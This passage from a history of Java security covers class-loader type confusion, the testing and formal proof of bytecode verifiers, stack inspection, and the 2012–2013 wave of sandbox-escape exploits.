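Each class passed verification because A and B each used C correctly under a different definition, and the verifier matched the two definitions by name. But if A's definition made a field private and B's made it public, B could change the field. An applet could use this flaw to alter almost any variable and call any method, including methods in machine code. It could rewrite the Security Manager's private data, change the record of where a class had come from so that the applet looked like local code, or bypass the new network check.

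To repair the flaw, Sun changed the JVM to keep its own table of the classes each loader returned and to request any name from a loader at most once. A single loader could then no longer return different classes for the same name.

Code could still treat an object of one class as an object of another if the two classes had the same name and came from different loaders. Saraswat (1997), in *Java is not type-safe*, demonstrated this on JDK 1.1.3 with a class called R, which had one private field containing the number 1. A second loader supplied a different class, also called R, in which the field was public. A third class, shared by both loaders, passed an object of the original R to code that expected the second R. That code read the private field and changed it to 300,960.

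Saraswat then added two fields to the impostor class ahead of the original one. The JVM read the original field at the position it had in that class, which was past the end of the real object, and returned 6,946,913, a number from unrelated memory. When the code called a method that only the impostor class had, the JVM crashed.

Saraswat traces the fault to what the JVM counted as a type. Because each loader has its own namespace, a type has to be a pair (N, L), where N is the name and L is the loader that defined the class. Sun's own book on the JVM states this. The JVM compared loaders when it checked a cast, but only names when it linked a field access or a method call. In the example, the bridge has a method that takes no arguments and returns an R. Call the first loader L and the second L′. The method and the code that calls it then have these signatures:

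| | What the bridge's method returns | What the caller expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing names | → R | → R | match, so the JVM links the call |
| Comparing types | → (R, L) | → (R, L′) | no match, so the JVM should refuse |

Saraswat considered three repairs and preferred to have the JVM compare types instead of names at linking. This would not slow later calls, but it would sometimes require the JVM to load a class early. Another repair was to allow only one class of each name, but then a loader could not control a program by giving it a restricted substitute for a library class. The third was to check the object's class at every field access and method call, which would slow every program down. Checking only the first time would not work, because a later object might come from a different loader.

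Whether an applet could exploit the flaw depended on the loaders in use. Saraswat argued that no bridge can arise if every loader that borrows a class from another loader also borrows every class that the borrowed class refers to. HotJava appeared to meet this condition because it borrowed only library classes, which referred only to one another. Someone would have to check this again whenever Sun added a class to the library. Programmers who wrote their own loaders could break type safety by accident.

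Looking back in 2002, Saraswat blamed the flaw on naive reasoning by Java's designers and noted that careful thinking had since produced a fix.

### The diagnosis

Dean and colleagues expected more flaws however many bugs Sun and Netscape patched, because they thought the design method was at fault. Neither the language nor the bytecode had a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each construct does. Nobody had formally described the type system either, so nobody could prove that the verifier enforced it. Dean and colleagues also thought the form of the bytecode made mistakes more likely. A compiler normally checks types on a tree that mirrors the structure of the source code, where it can judge each part from its immediate pieces. Bytecode is a flat list of instructions with jumps, so the verifier has to reconcile every possible path.

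Sun and Netscape had no formal security policy, the first requirement in the US Defense Department's standard for trusted computer systems. Without one, it was unclear how a correct implementation should behave. Nor had anyone identified Java's trusted computing base, the code its security depended on. That code was scattered through the verifier, the interpreter, the library and, in HotJava's case, the entire browser. Dean and colleagues believed that just listing the trusted parts would have exposed the problems they exploited.

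There was no audit trail either. After an attack, the owner of a hostile site could replace the applet with a harmless one, and the user would have no record of which files the original had opened or which machines it had contacted.

They also judged the Security Manager as a reference monitor, the standard term for a component that rules on every request for access. A reference monitor has to have three properties, and they found weaknesses in all three:

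| Required property | Weakness in the Security Manager |
|---|---|
| Always invoked | The library's programmers had to remember to call it before each sensitive operation. If they forgot, the operation went ahead |
| Tamperproof | In the beta, any subclass could change one of its variables. Sun fixed that, but an applet with its own class loader could change all of them |
| Verifiable | It was written in Java, which had no precise semantics, and its network check contained a logical error |

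Dean and colleagues recall an earlier attempt to get security from a programming language, described in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. The developers tried to define a secure subset of Fortran but overlooked some consequences of one construct, the assigned GOTO, which jumps to a location stored in a variable. That oversight was enough to break the whole system. The constructor flaw in Java is a close parallel, because one unusual pattern of bytecode that the designers had not considered gave an applet control of everything that types protected.

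The lack of formal definitions explains some of the flaws better than others. A formal definition of bytecode would have forced the designers to specify what happens when a constructor fails, and a formal definition of linking would have required them to specify what a class name means. It is less clear that either would have helped with the network rule. The designers knew what they wanted and the rule was easy to state, but their implementation relied on information from an untrusted server.

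Class loading is the best evidence that the breaches were not caused by careless programming alone. Sun redesigned it for JDK 1.1 and again for the next version, yet in July 1998 Balfanz, Dean and colleagues reported that a malicious loader could still replace built-in types. An applet needed another flaw to exploit this, and they knew of such a flaw only in Netscape. In *Improving the Platform*, McGraw and Felten (1999) cite class loading against the claim that Java's problems were all superficial bugs. They also note that Java still had no formal security model and no logging.

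Dean and colleagues concluded that Java could not easily be made secure without significant changes to the language, the bytecode and the runtime. They did not recommend a rival, and they guessed that competing systems would have done about as badly under the same scrutiny.

### Testing verifiers automatically

The Princeton researchers found flaws by reading source code, which is slow and requires the vendor's cooperation. The Kimera project at the University of Washington automated the search. Its members wrote their own verifier from the JVM specification, as a single component, and needed a low-effort way to test it.

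Sirer's *Testing Java Virtual Machines* describes how the Kimera team tested bytecode verifiers. The team wrote five valid class files by hand, covering as many bytecode features as possible. A program then made variants, each with one byte changed at random, and ran every variant through Kimera's verifier and those of Sun, Netscape and Microsoft. A person investigated any disagreement. The bug was usually in the commercial verifier when only Kimera's rejected a file, and in Kimera's when only Kimera's accepted it.

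Random changes worked well because bytecode is compact. Class files refer to types, names and constants by number, so changing one byte can substitute a different type and leave the rest of the file intact. The tests exercised 75% of the verifier's checks within an hour and 81% within a day.

About fifteen minutes of testing revealed one of the worst flaws. A class file can give a starting value for a constant field, and the commercial verifiers did not check that value's type. A field that should have held text could start with a number, which the JVM then used as a memory address, so a program could read any part of memory. The flaw was not in the verifier's simulation of each method, the sophisticated part of Sun's design, because the starting value is not part of any method.

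In April 1997, *Security Flaws in SUN JDK 1.1.1 and 1.0.2* (Sirer, McDirmid and Bershad, 1997) listed 24 flaws in Sun's verifiers. Ten of them occurred in both versions.

| Kind of flaw | JDK 1.0.2 | JDK 1.1.1 | Distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type safety | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Illegal combinations of access rules, such as a method both private and protected | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Malformed instructions or files | 6 | 4 | 7 |
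| Total | 19 | 15 | 24 |

The team also found 17 flaws in Microsoft's verifier. McGraw and Felten (1999) report in *Verifying the Verifier* that ten of them were also in Sun's, including the most serious, which let code turn numbers into references.

These counts don't measure the number of ways to break in, because some of the flaws were harmless at the time. The JVM caught four of those in JDK 1.1.1 at a later stage. The tests on JDK 1.0.2 used a command that Sun later said was not a reliable way to check applets. But Sirer and colleagues used the worst flaw to reach any object in that version's JVM, and they stressed that their list was incomplete.

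The method could also miss flaws. If every verifier made the same mistake, their results would match and nobody would investigate. Each test was a single class, so the tests did not exercise the checks on how classes fit together and could not have found the confusion over class names that Dean's group and Saraswat described. Small changes to simple files also did not produce complicated code, so the team wrote a grammar that generated long programs. The first program, which contained deeply nested subroutines, made Sun's JDK 1.0.2 access memory illegally on one type of computer. Subroutines were already the hardest part of bytecode to verify.

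Sun and Microsoft released patches. The University of Washington's *UW system helps improve Java security on Microsoft, Sun web browsers* (1997) reports that the researchers knew of no attacks that had used the flaws. Sun publicised only one of the flaws, ahead of Kimera's announcement, and suggested that many type errors would merely crash the browser. The team responded in June with a new flaw that at first seemed only to crash HotJava. McGraw and Felten (1999), in *The Vacuum Bug*, report that the team developed the flaw into a demonstration that could read private encryption keys from the browser's memory.

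### Was open review working?

Java's supporters could point out that friendly researchers were finding the flaws and vendors were fixing them. In *Java and Web-Executable Object Security*, Shoffner and Hughes (1996) argued that Sun had opened its source code and algorithms to scrutiny so that people could expose flaws and fix them quickly. McGraw and Felten's *A Chronology of Problems* (1999) offers some support. Of the 16 serious flaws it lists between February 1996 and July 1998, outsiders found 15 and Sun's researchers one. Vendors often had a fix in the next beta.

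Quick repairs seem to have depended partly on publicity. Steve Gibbons, working independently of the Princeton group, had reported the network flaw to Sun about four weeks before the group announced it, but Sun had not fixed it. After a story in *USA Today*, Sun and Netscape promised a fix within days.

Researchers kept finding flaws after Sun fixed the early ones. In May 1996 Mueller wrote that Sun's current release fixed all the well-publicized breaches. In June researchers found two more, each of which gave an applet full control of the user's machine. No major flaw came to light between August 1996 and February 1997, and some of Java's promoters began to claim that none remained. Then Sun released JDK 1.1, and researchers found new ones. McGraw and Felten conclude that flaws tend to follow major releases, because each release adds a lot of new code to an already complicated system. After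 Java 2 came out, Karsten Sohr at the University of Marburg found another serious flaw in the verifier, as McGraw reported in *Vulnerability plagues Java implementations*.

Perry Metzger, a critic on the Cypherpunks mailing list, had raised a different objection in March 1996. He warned that researchers might discover a major flaw months after criminals had. In *What These Problems Teach Us*, McGraw and Felten (1999) say there was no convincing evidence that anyone had used such an applet to break into a system. But Java kept no log of what applets did, so a successful attack could easily have gone unnoticed.

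## 1998 to 2006: giving the verifier a specification and a proof

Sun's official description of the verifier was about twenty pages of prose. Sun also distributed its verifier's source code, but the code did not match the prose in places. When two verifiers gave different answers, often nobody could settle which was right. From 1998, researchers wrote definitions precise enough to prove theorems about, first on paper and later with software that checked every step.

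Stata and Abadi (1998), in *A Type System for Java Bytecode Subroutines*, proposed to define the verifier with typing rules. Sun's description was a procedure: start with these types, merge those, repeat until nothing changes. Typing rules describe the answer that the procedure should reach. Suppose someone supplies a table that gives the register types F_i and the stack types S_i before every instruction i in a method. The rules decide whether the table is right by looking at one instruction at a time. For an instruction that loads register x, the rule is

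F_{i+1} = F_i and S_{i+1} = F_i[x] · S_i

so the registers keep their types and the stack gains the type of register x on top. A method is well typed if some table satisfies the rules at every instruction. Finding the table is a separate problem. Stata and Abadi noted that inferring the types may matter in practice, but that only the checking is crucial for security.

### Subroutines

Java's `finally` was the hardest part of the language to write rules for, because several execution paths share its cleanup subroutine. The `jsr` instruction jumps to the subroutine and pushes a return address, which is the position of the instruction after the `jsr`. The subroutine saves that address in a register, and a `ret` instruction later jumps to whatever address the register holds.

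In Stata and Abadi's example, register 2 holds an integer on one path into the subroutine and a reference to an exception on another. Each path uses its own value again after the subroutine returns, so register 2 has no single type while the subroutine runs.

This is dangerous because the return address is an ordinary value, so a program could save an old one and return to the wrong place. The code there might read register 2 as an integer when it holds a reference to the exception, which would turn the reference into a number.

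Stata and Abadi dealt with the registers by leaving some of them out of the table. Inside a subroutine that starts at L, the table lists only the registers that the subroutine may use. For every other register y, a `jsr` at position i has to satisfy

F_{i+1}[y] = F_i[y]

so the register has the same type after the call as before it. For the return address they introduced a type, (ret-from L), and a `ret` inside the subroutine accepts nothing else. This rules out another subroutine's return address, but not one left over from an earlier call to the same subroutine. The rule for `jsr` therefore also rejects the call if a value of type (ret-from L) is already on the stack or in a register that the subroutine can use.

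To prove the rules sound, Stata and Abadi defined a machine that was easier to reason about because it kept return addresses on a separate stack, where the program could not misuse them. They showed that, for well-typed programs, each step of the real machine corresponds to a step of the easier one. Their theorem states that if a well-typed program stops, it has reached a `halt` instruction and its stack matches the table, so it can't have stopped because an instruction received the wrong kind of value. The proof covers a language with nine instructions and no objects, while Java bytecode has about 200 instructions.

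When Stata and Abadi compared their rules with Sun's code, they also found that Sun's verifier accepted some subroutines that call themselves, although Sun's specification banned them. They thought this was harmless but recommended correcting the code anyway.

Others later found simpler ways to handle subroutines. Leroy describes verifiers that analyse a subroutine separately for each call, so that the types from different calls never mix. If subroutines are nested N deep and each is called k times, the verifier analyses the innermost one k^N times, but Java methods rarely have subroutines nested even two deep. Another option is to copy the subroutine's code into every place that calls it. Klein and Wildmoser (2003), in *Verified Bytecode Subroutines*, note that Sun eventually banned subroutines from the KVM, its virtual machine for small devices.

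### Objects that are not ready yet

Sun's verifier gave each new object a temporary type based on the `new` instruction that created it, and treated all references with the same temporary type as pointing to one object. Freund and Mitchell, in *A Type System for Object Initialization in the Java Bytecode Language*, expressed this as typing rules and proved that a program which satisfies them initialises every object before using it. When they added Stata and Abadi's rules for subroutines, they found a flaw in Sun's verifier. A method could call a subroutine twice and obtain two uninitialised objects from the same `new` instruction. Both had the same temporary type, so when the program initialised one, the verifier treated both as initialised. Sun had guarded against this in loops but missed it in subroutines. The flaw was present as late as JDK 1.1.4, and Sun fixed it after Freund and Mitchell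 reported it.

Formal work found a rule missing from Sun's verifier, and also showed that Sun's precaution for loops was unnecessary. Leroy reports a proof by Alessandro Coglio that, in a method without subroutines, merging already prevents the problem. No object from a given `new` can exist the first time the program reaches that instruction. If one is in a register on a later pass through the loop, the verifier merges its temporary type with the type the register had the first time and gets ⊤, which makes the register unreadable.

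Freund and Mitchell (2003), in *A Type System for the Java Bytecode Language and Verifier*, extended the rules to cover classes, interfaces, arrays, exceptions and subroutines together, and built a prototype verifier from the extended rules. They left out packages, concurrency and access levels such as `private`, among other things, saying these would add cases but no hard problems.

### Making class loaders agree

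Typing rules for a single method could not stop the JVM from confusing two classes that had the same name but came from different loaders. Saraswat's preferred fix would sometimes have made the JVM load a class early, but Java was designed to load classes as late as possible.

Liang and Bracha (1998), in *Dynamic Class Loading in the Java Virtual Machine*, gave Sun's solution, which was to record what has to be true and check it later. Write T^L for the class that loader L produces when asked for the name T. Suppose a class defined by loader L1 calls a method of a class defined by loader L2. If T0 is the method's return type and T1 to Tn are the types of its arguments, the JVM records the constraints

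Tk^L1 = Tk^L2, for every k from 0 to n.

It does the same when a class uses another class's field or overrides an inherited method. The JVM checks the constraints whenever it loads a class or adds a constraint, and rejects any step that would break one.

In Saraswat's example, the call through the bridge produces the constraint R^L = R^L′. If the two loaders have already supplied different classes called R, the JVM raises an error when it links the call. If only one has supplied R, the program continues, and the JVM raises the error if the other loader later tries to supply a different R. The constraints also combine, so if T^L1 = T^L2 and T^L2 = T^L3, then L1 and L3 cannot have different versions of T, even if L2 never loads T.

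Sun included loading constraints in JDK 1.2. Liang and Bracha wrote that the flaw had posed no immediate security risk, because applets could not create class loaders. That ban had already failed once, in 1996.

Coglio and Goldberg (2001), in *Type safety in the JVM*, found more type-safety flaws in Java 1.2 that Liang and Bracha's constraints did not cover. They found them while writing a mathematical specification of the verifier and class loaders. The constraints applied to classes that exchange objects, but the verifier also relied on class names in its own checks. When two branches of a method joined, for example, it found the classes' common superclass and recorded only the name, which the running program could then resolve to a different class. The verifier made similar assumptions about calls to a superclass's methods and about the names of the library's `Object` and `String` classes.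 In Coglio and Goldberg's tests, a program read a floating-point number as if it were an integer.

Java 1.3 fixed some of these flaws indirectly, by restricting access to the library's packages. Coglio and Goldberg proposed a more general repair: having the verifier also record constraints of the form "this name must resolve to a subtype of that one". They could not say whether Sun's specification or its code was at fault, because the specification was written in informal English. They also said that writing a formal model often uncovers mistakes before anyone tries to prove anything about it.

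### A verifier checked by machine

Proofs on paper can contain mistakes too, and a proof about a verifier has many similar cases that are easy to get wrong. In *Verified Bytecode Verifiers* (2002), Gerwin Klein and Tobias Nipkow used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof follows from the rules of its logic. They presented what they called the first machine-checked proof of a verifier for a nontrivial part of the JVM. They proved the algorithm itself correct, and its Isabelle definition can be turned almost directly into a running program.

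They began by defining what a verifier is, without mentioning Java. Let ss be the table of types at the start, which contains little more than the types of the method's parameters. A function bcv is a bytecode verifier if, for every such table,

bcv(ss) contains no error ⇔ there is a well-typed table ts with ss ≤ ts.

Here ss ≤ ts means that each entry in ts is at least as general as the corresponding entry in ss. Read from left to right, the condition means that the verifier accepts only methods that have a valid table, and from right to left, that it never rejects a method that has one.

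Their first main theorem is that the worklist algorithm, which Sun's verifier also used, meets this definition under four conditions:

- Any two states have a least upper bound, if an error counts as the most general state.
- No chain of ever more general states goes on forever.
- Giving an instruction more general types never makes its result more specific, and the result is always a legal state.
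- Every jump stays inside the method.

They then showed that their model of Java meets the conditions, provided each class has at most one direct superclass and every chain of superclasses ends.

This connects the algorithm to the typing rules, but not yet to what happens when the program runs. A second theorem, which builds on earlier work by Pusch, does that. Let Φ be the tables for all the methods in a program, and let s and t be states of the running machine, with actual values in memory. Then

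Φ is well typed, s fits Φ, and s →* t ⇒ t fits Φ.

The arrow means the machine can get from s to t in any number of steps. If the values match the predicted types at the start, they still match at every later point. The machine in the model never checks types as it runs, so the theorem justifies leaving those checks out.

The model, µJava, has thirteen instructions for registers and constants, integer addition, jumps, creating objects, reading and writing fields, casts and method calls. It has no threads, interfaces, packages or access levels, and the 2002 version has no subroutines or exception handling. A µJava program is a list of classes that the machine already has, so there are no class files to read and no class loaders that could resolve the same name to different classes.

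Klein and Nipkow next added object initialisation, including the rule that a constructor must call its superclass's constructor before it returns. Breaking that rule had let applets create class loaders in 1996. Klein and Wildmoser then added exceptions and subroutines. In *A machine-checked model for a Java-like language, virtual machine, and compiler* (2006), Klein and Nipkow combined a source language called Jinja, a compiler, a virtual machine and a verifier in one model. They proved that the compiler preserves a program's meaning and types. They call Jinja a compromise between realism and a semantics clear enough to work with.

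### Sending the types along with the code

Sun's verifier had to work out the table of types itself, which was a problem on small devices. According to Leroy, a typical Java smart card had a processor about a thousand times slower than a personal computer's and one or two kilobytes of working memory, which was too little to hold the table. The card also had rewritable permanent memory, but writing to it was very slow and gradually wore it out.

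In lightweight verification, the producer of the bytecode, rather than the JVM, computes the types at each point that a jump can lead to. The producer ships these types with the bytecode as annotations, now usually called stack maps, and the JVM checks that they are right in one pass through the code.

The factorial method has two such points, the head of the loop at step 3 and the end at step 11. Its stack map is short:

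| Before step | Stack | Register 0 (`n`) | Register 1 (`result`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | empty | int | int |
| 11 | empty | int | int |

The JVM makes a single pass:

| Steps | What the JVM does |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Works out the types as usual, starting with ⊤ in register 1. After step 2, both registers hold integers |
| 3 | Compares these types with the map for step 3. They agree, so it continues with the types from the map |
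| 4 | Checks that the types also agree with the map for step 11, where this instruction may jump |
| 5–9 | Works out the types one instruction at a time |
| 10 | Checks that the types agree with the map for step 3, where this instruction jumps. It does not go through the loop again |
| 11–12 | Starts from the map for step 11 and checks that the method returns an integer |

The types agree if each one that the JVM has worked out is a subtype of the one in the map.

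Sun's original verifier had to return to the loop to catch the version of this method that stores null in register 1 just before the `goto`. With the stack map, the JVM rejects the method at the `goto`, because null is not an integer. A dishonest producer could change the map to give register 1 the type ⊤. Both routes into the loop would then match the map, but the JVM would still reject the method because step 5 could not load the register as an integer. False annotations can cause the JVM to reject good code, but not to accept bad code.

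The JVM only reads the type annotations, so it can keep them in permanent memory without wearing it out. In early versions, they took up about half as much space as the code itself. Later work reduced this by leaving out types that the JVM could easily compute during its pass. The gain in speed was modest because the original algorithm usually examines each instruction at most twice. Sun used the method in the KVM, and Klein and Nipkow proved in Isabelle that it accepts the right programs. Mainstream Java adopted stack maps in version 6, at the end of 2006.

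Leroy also describes a verifier for smart cards that needs no annotations. It requires each register to keep one type throughout a method, and the stack to be empty at every jump. Ordinary compilers do not produce such code, so a program outside the card rewrites their output first, which makes it less than 2% longer. The card verifies the result, so it doesn't have to trust the rewriting program.

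The idea for lightweight verification came from George Necula and Peter Lee's proof-carrying code. The producer attaches a proof that the code obeys the recipient's safety rules, and the recipient runs a small program that checks the proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it takes ingenuity. A stack map is a simple case, in which the safety rules are the JVM's type rules and the evidence is a table of types. In both cases the compiler is outside the trusted computing base, and the recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the code or what tools they used.

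### Flaws outside the models

None of these theorems was about a verifier in people's browsers. Sun's verifier was written by hand, and a proof about µJava could not rule out programming mistakes in Sun's code. Coglio and Goldberg's group derived a complete verifier from a formal specification and suggested testing commercial verifiers against such programs, as the Kimera project had done using its own verifier.

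The models also left out many of the flaws found in practice. Most of the flaws that Kimera had found in Sun's verifiers involved access rules or malformed instructions and files, and µJava had neither. The type-safety flaws were the most dangerous, so the researchers were right to start with type safety, but even the worst of these flaws was outside the code of any method.

Maintainers were still repairing class-file handling in 2025 and 2026. Azul's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Fixes for October 2025* (2025) includes a change titled "Enhance bytecode verification" for Java 8, 11, 17 and 21. Azul lists no CVE number for it and does not describe a fault, so the change may have been a precaution.

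Two later entries concern OpenJ9, an open-source alternative to HotSpot. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-16440 openj9* (2026) describes a class file that could crash the JVM because its annotations (notes that programmers attach to code, unrelated to stack maps) were nested too deeply. Red Hat released fixes in September 2026. AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-16441 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) describes a flaw in how OpenJ9 chose methods, rather than in verification. When a superclass had been recompiled with one of its methods left without a body, OpenJ9 wrongly ran a default method from an interface instead. AKAOMA records no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability.

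The flaws with a known cause all involved something that µJava lacked in 2002:

| Flaw | Where | Cause | Missing from µJava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier treats two new objects as one | JDK 1.1.4 | A subroutine runs the same `new` twice | Subroutines (added in 2003) |
| Verifier mistakes one class for another | Java 1.2 | Loaders give the same name to different classes | Competing class loaders |
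| Class file crashes the JVM | OpenJ9 up to 0.60 | Deeply nested annotations | Class files |
| JVM runs the wrong method | OpenJ9 up to 0.60 | A superclass has changed since the program was compiled | Interfaces |

These cases suggest that a proof about the central algorithm leaves much of the JVM's trusted computing base unexamined, but they are too few to show that the modelled parts of real verifiers were free of flaws.

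### When the memory is wrong

The protection a correct verifier gives also depends on the hardware. In 2003, Govindavajhala and Appel showed in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* that a single wrong bit in memory could be enough to defeat type safety. They designed a Java program so that almost any memory error in its address space would let the program take control of the JVM. The attack worked even if the verifier had no mistakes, because type checking assumes that a value stays the same until the program changes it. Klein and Nipkow's theorem doesn't cover such errors, since the machine in it changes state only by executing instructions.

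Govindavajhala and Appel measured the attack on Sun's and IBM's virtual machines. When one bit in the program's data changed, the program could then run arbitrary code about 70% of the time. Errors that changed several bits succeeded less often. On an ordinary computer, an attacker might wait a long time for an error to occur. Govindavajhala and Appel thought the danger was greatest for smart cards and tamper-resistant computers, where the attacker may have the device in hand. They considered all conventional Java and .NET virtual machines vulnerable, and thought the technique would also work against proof-carrying code.

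Memory errors later became easier to cause. Project Zero, Google's security research team, demonstrated attacks using Rowhammer, a fault in many memory modules made from 2010 onwards. Repeatedly reading one row of memory can flip bits in the rows next to it, so software alone can cause errors. Rowhammer also bypasses the processor's memory protection and lets one process affect another, so moving untrusted code into a separate process does not by itself remove the danger.

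## 1998 to 2016: fine-grained permissions and the wave of exploits

The original sandbox gave programs on the user's disk full access to the system and applets from the network very little. Developers complained that this ruled out many useful programs. For example, a word processor written as an applet could not have opened the user's documents.

In 1997 Sun introduced signed applets with JDK 1.1. A developer could digitally sign an applet, which let the JVM confirm that nobody had changed the files since. If the user trusted the signer, the applet got the same access as a program on the disk. Applets still got either full access or almost none. Wallach and colleagues describe a signature as an endorsement and note that it doesn't prove who wrote the program, because someone else can strip it off and add their own.

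Version 4.0 of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers could give an applet some privileges without giving it all of them. In Microsoft's system, the signature listed the privileges that the signer thought the applet should have, and the browser decided whether to grant them before loading the code. In Netscape's, the applet requested privileges while it was running. It could have several signers, and an objection to any one of them was enough for the browser to refuse a privilege. These decisions often fell to users who knew little about security. Wallach and colleagues suggested ready-made bundles such as "typical game privileges", which would cover limited file access, full-screen graphics and a connection to the game's server.

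Sun built permissions of this kind into Java itself in version 1.2, which it released in December 1998.

### Permissions and the call stack

In Java 1.2, the JVM gives every class permissions when it loads it. These depend on where the class came from and who signed it, and an administrator can adjust them in a policy file. The library's own classes have every permission. A file permission specifies a path and an action, so a policy can let an applet read a folder but not write to it.

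A few of the permissions are each as good as having them all, even though they look independent of one another. Adam Gowdiak, who founded Security Explorations, a Polish company that spent years looking for flaws in Java, puts the permission to create class loaders in this group (*Java in(security)*, 2016). A program with this permission can use its own loader to load a class with full permissions. Gowdiak found that cloud services at both Oracle and Google had granted this permission to their customers' programs.

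Knowing each class's permissions is not enough to decide whether to allow a request, because a request usually passes through several classes. Suppose an applet called `Game` needs one of the computer's settings, which the library keeps in a file that applets may not read. `Game` calls a library method, `readProp`, which calls another, `openFile`. `openFile` calls the Security Manager before opening the file.

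The Security Manager then does stack inspection. It goes through the call stack from the newest method to the oldest and checks that each method's class has permission to read the file. When it reaches `Game`, which doesn't, it throws an exception.

That default is sensible, but here it blocks a harmless request. Sun therefore let trusted code make a request under its own permissions, even if its caller lacks them. If `readProp` calls `openFile` inside the `doPrivileged` method, the search stops at `readProp`, before it reaches the applet.

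| Method on the stack, newest first | May its class read the file? | Ordinary call | Call inside `doPrivileged` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `FileAccess.openFile` (library) | yes | passes | passes |
| `SystemProperties.readProp` (library) | yes | passes | passes, and the search ends |
| `Game.start` (applet) | no | fails | not reached |
| Result | | exception | the file opens |

To state the rule exactly, number the methods on the stack from 1 (the newest) to n (the oldest), and let P_i be the permissions of the class that method i belongs to. A request that needs permission p succeeds if

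p ∈ P_1 ∩ P_2 ∩ ... ∩ P_k

where k is the newest method that has called `doPrivileged`, or n if none has. The intersection includes P_k, so an applet gains nothing by calling `doPrivileged` itself. The search would still check the applet's own permissions before stopping.

This also solved the problem of the font file without any counting of method calls, because the library could read the font inside `doPrivileged`.

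Searching from the newest method prevents what Wallach and colleagues call a luring attack, in which trusted code turns on a privilege and then calls untrusted code. The library often calls an applet's methods, for instance to report a mouse click. If the library has already called `doPrivileged` and the applet's method then tries to open a file, the search reaches the applet's method before the library code, and the request fails.

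Stack inspection covers only methods that have not yet finished. An applet could change a file name stored in a shared object and then return. If library code later opened that file inside `doPrivileged`, the check would not consider the applet, even though the applet had chosen the file. Martín Abadi and Cédric Fournet proposed in 2003 that the check should also consider every method that had already run, but Java continued to inspect only the stack.

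Wallach and colleagues compared stack inspection with relying on capabilities for everything, including files. With capabilities, an applet could open files only through a file-system object it held, and that object could be limited to one folder. Java would not need to search the stack. But any Java program could create a file object by naming the library's class, so Sun would have had to make major changes to the library and all the programs that relied on it.

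### When trusted code becomes a confused deputy

Code that calls `doPrivileged` has to limit what its caller can make it do. In the example, `readProp` always opens the same file and returns only one setting. If the applet could choose the file, it could use `readProp` to read anything on the disk. `readProp` would then be a confused deputy, meaning trusted code that is tricked into using its own authority on behalf of untrusted code.

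A reviewer can look for this mistake by searching the library for `doPrivileged`. But the library also gave out authority less visibly, through methods that skipped the stack inspection if their immediate caller met a condition, usually that it belonged to the library. *Hardening Java's Access Control by Abolishing Implicit Privilege Elevation* (Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues, 2017) called these exceptions shortcuts. They made the library run faster and made it easier to write.

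Suppose `openFile` skips the full stack inspection when its immediate caller is a library class, so `readProp` doesn't need `doPrivileged`. Years later, another programmer adds a convenience method to the library that takes a file name from its caller, puts a slash in front and passes the result to `openFile`. The new method doesn't mention permissions and would be harmless in most software. Here it lets any applet open any file, because the immediate caller of `openFile` is now a library class. With a full stack inspection, the Security Manager would have found the applet one step further back.

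Exploits often used reflection, which lets a running program look up classes, methods and fields by name. Testing tools and debuggers need it, and the Java library uses it widely. Several of its methods check only the immediate caller to determine what is allowed. For example, `Class.forName` finds a class using the caller's class loader. If an applet can get a library class to make the call, `Class.forName` uses the library's loader, which can load anything.

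Method handles, which Java 7 introduced in 2011, gave programs another way to look up and call methods. Like reflection, they relied on identifying the caller. Gowdiak argues that neither feature fits Java's security model well. To make reflection safe, Oracle had to skip some methods when searching the stack and add extra ones elsewhere.

The shortcuts also brought back the fragile counting of stack entries that Sun had introduced stack inspection to replace. One check in Java 7 update 25, from 2013, treated the fourth entry on the stack as the code that made the request. Splitting a method in two, normally a harmless change, could have moved the wrong caller into that position. Elsewhere in the library, a comment for maintainers read "Don't refactor".

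### Java becomes a leading target

Oracle bought Sun in January 2010 and released Java 7 in July 2011. By then Java was an attractive target. Security Explorations cited figures of 1.1 billion desktop computers with Java and 930 million downloads a year. The victim only had to visit a web page, and the same attack could work on several operating systems. Gowdiak notes that an attack was also likely to be reliable, because exploiting most Java flaws did not require corrupting memory in exactly the right way.

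The largest outbreak on Apple computers came from a program called Flashback. In February 2012, Oracle fixed the Java flaw that Flashback used, but Apple distributed its own version of Java and was slower to release the fix. By April, according to Krebs on Security (2012), criminals had added the flaw to exploit kits, which are packaged tools for attacking visitors to web pages. According to Doctor Web's *A chronology of the BackDoor.Flashback.39 epidemic*, the company registered some of the addresses that infected machines used to contact their controllers and counted the machines that connected. It had found 550,000 Macs by 4 April, when Apple's update was just reaching users, and more than 650,000 by 10 April. Kaspersky Lab separately confirmed a figure above 600,000.

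Security Explorations began reporting flaws to Oracle the same spring. It first announced 19 weaknesses and 12 programs that escaped the sandbox completely. Most involved reflection checks that relied on the immediate caller. On 25 September, Security Explorations' *Critical security issue affecting Java SE 5/6/7* (2012) announced the project's fiftieth issue, which allowed a complete sandbox escape in all three versions of Java. Gowdiak says Oracle took four months to release a fix that Security Explorations wrote in 28 minutes.

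| Vendor's version of Java | Issues reported by November 2012 | Complete escapes by November 2012 | Issues reported by March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 31 | 17 | 44 |
| IBM | 17 | 10 | 26 |
| Apple | 2 | 1 | 2 |

On January 10, 2013, US-CERT's *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability* (2013) warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Java 7 that let an applet grant itself permission to run any code. US-CERT, part of the Department of Homeland Security, advised people to disable Java in their browsers. Engadget's *US-CERT warns users to disable Java in web browsers* (2013) reported two days later that Apple and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, were already blocking it.

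Oracle quickly released update 11, but on 14 January US-CERT's *CERT Releases Oracle Java 7 Security Advisory* (2013) recommended temporarily disabling Java anyway because of the "number and severity" of its flaws. Four days later, Security Explorations' *Java 7 Update 11 confirmed to be vulnerable* (2013) announced another complete escape from the sandbox, using two new flaws. By 5 March, US-CERT (2013) had issued an alert about yet another.

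Attackers also used Java to get into Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter in 2013. According to Gowdiak, Cisco attributed 91% of the signs of compromise it recorded that year to Java. The figure covers only what Cisco's products detected, so Java's share of all break-ins may have been different, but it shows that attackers relied heavily on Java.

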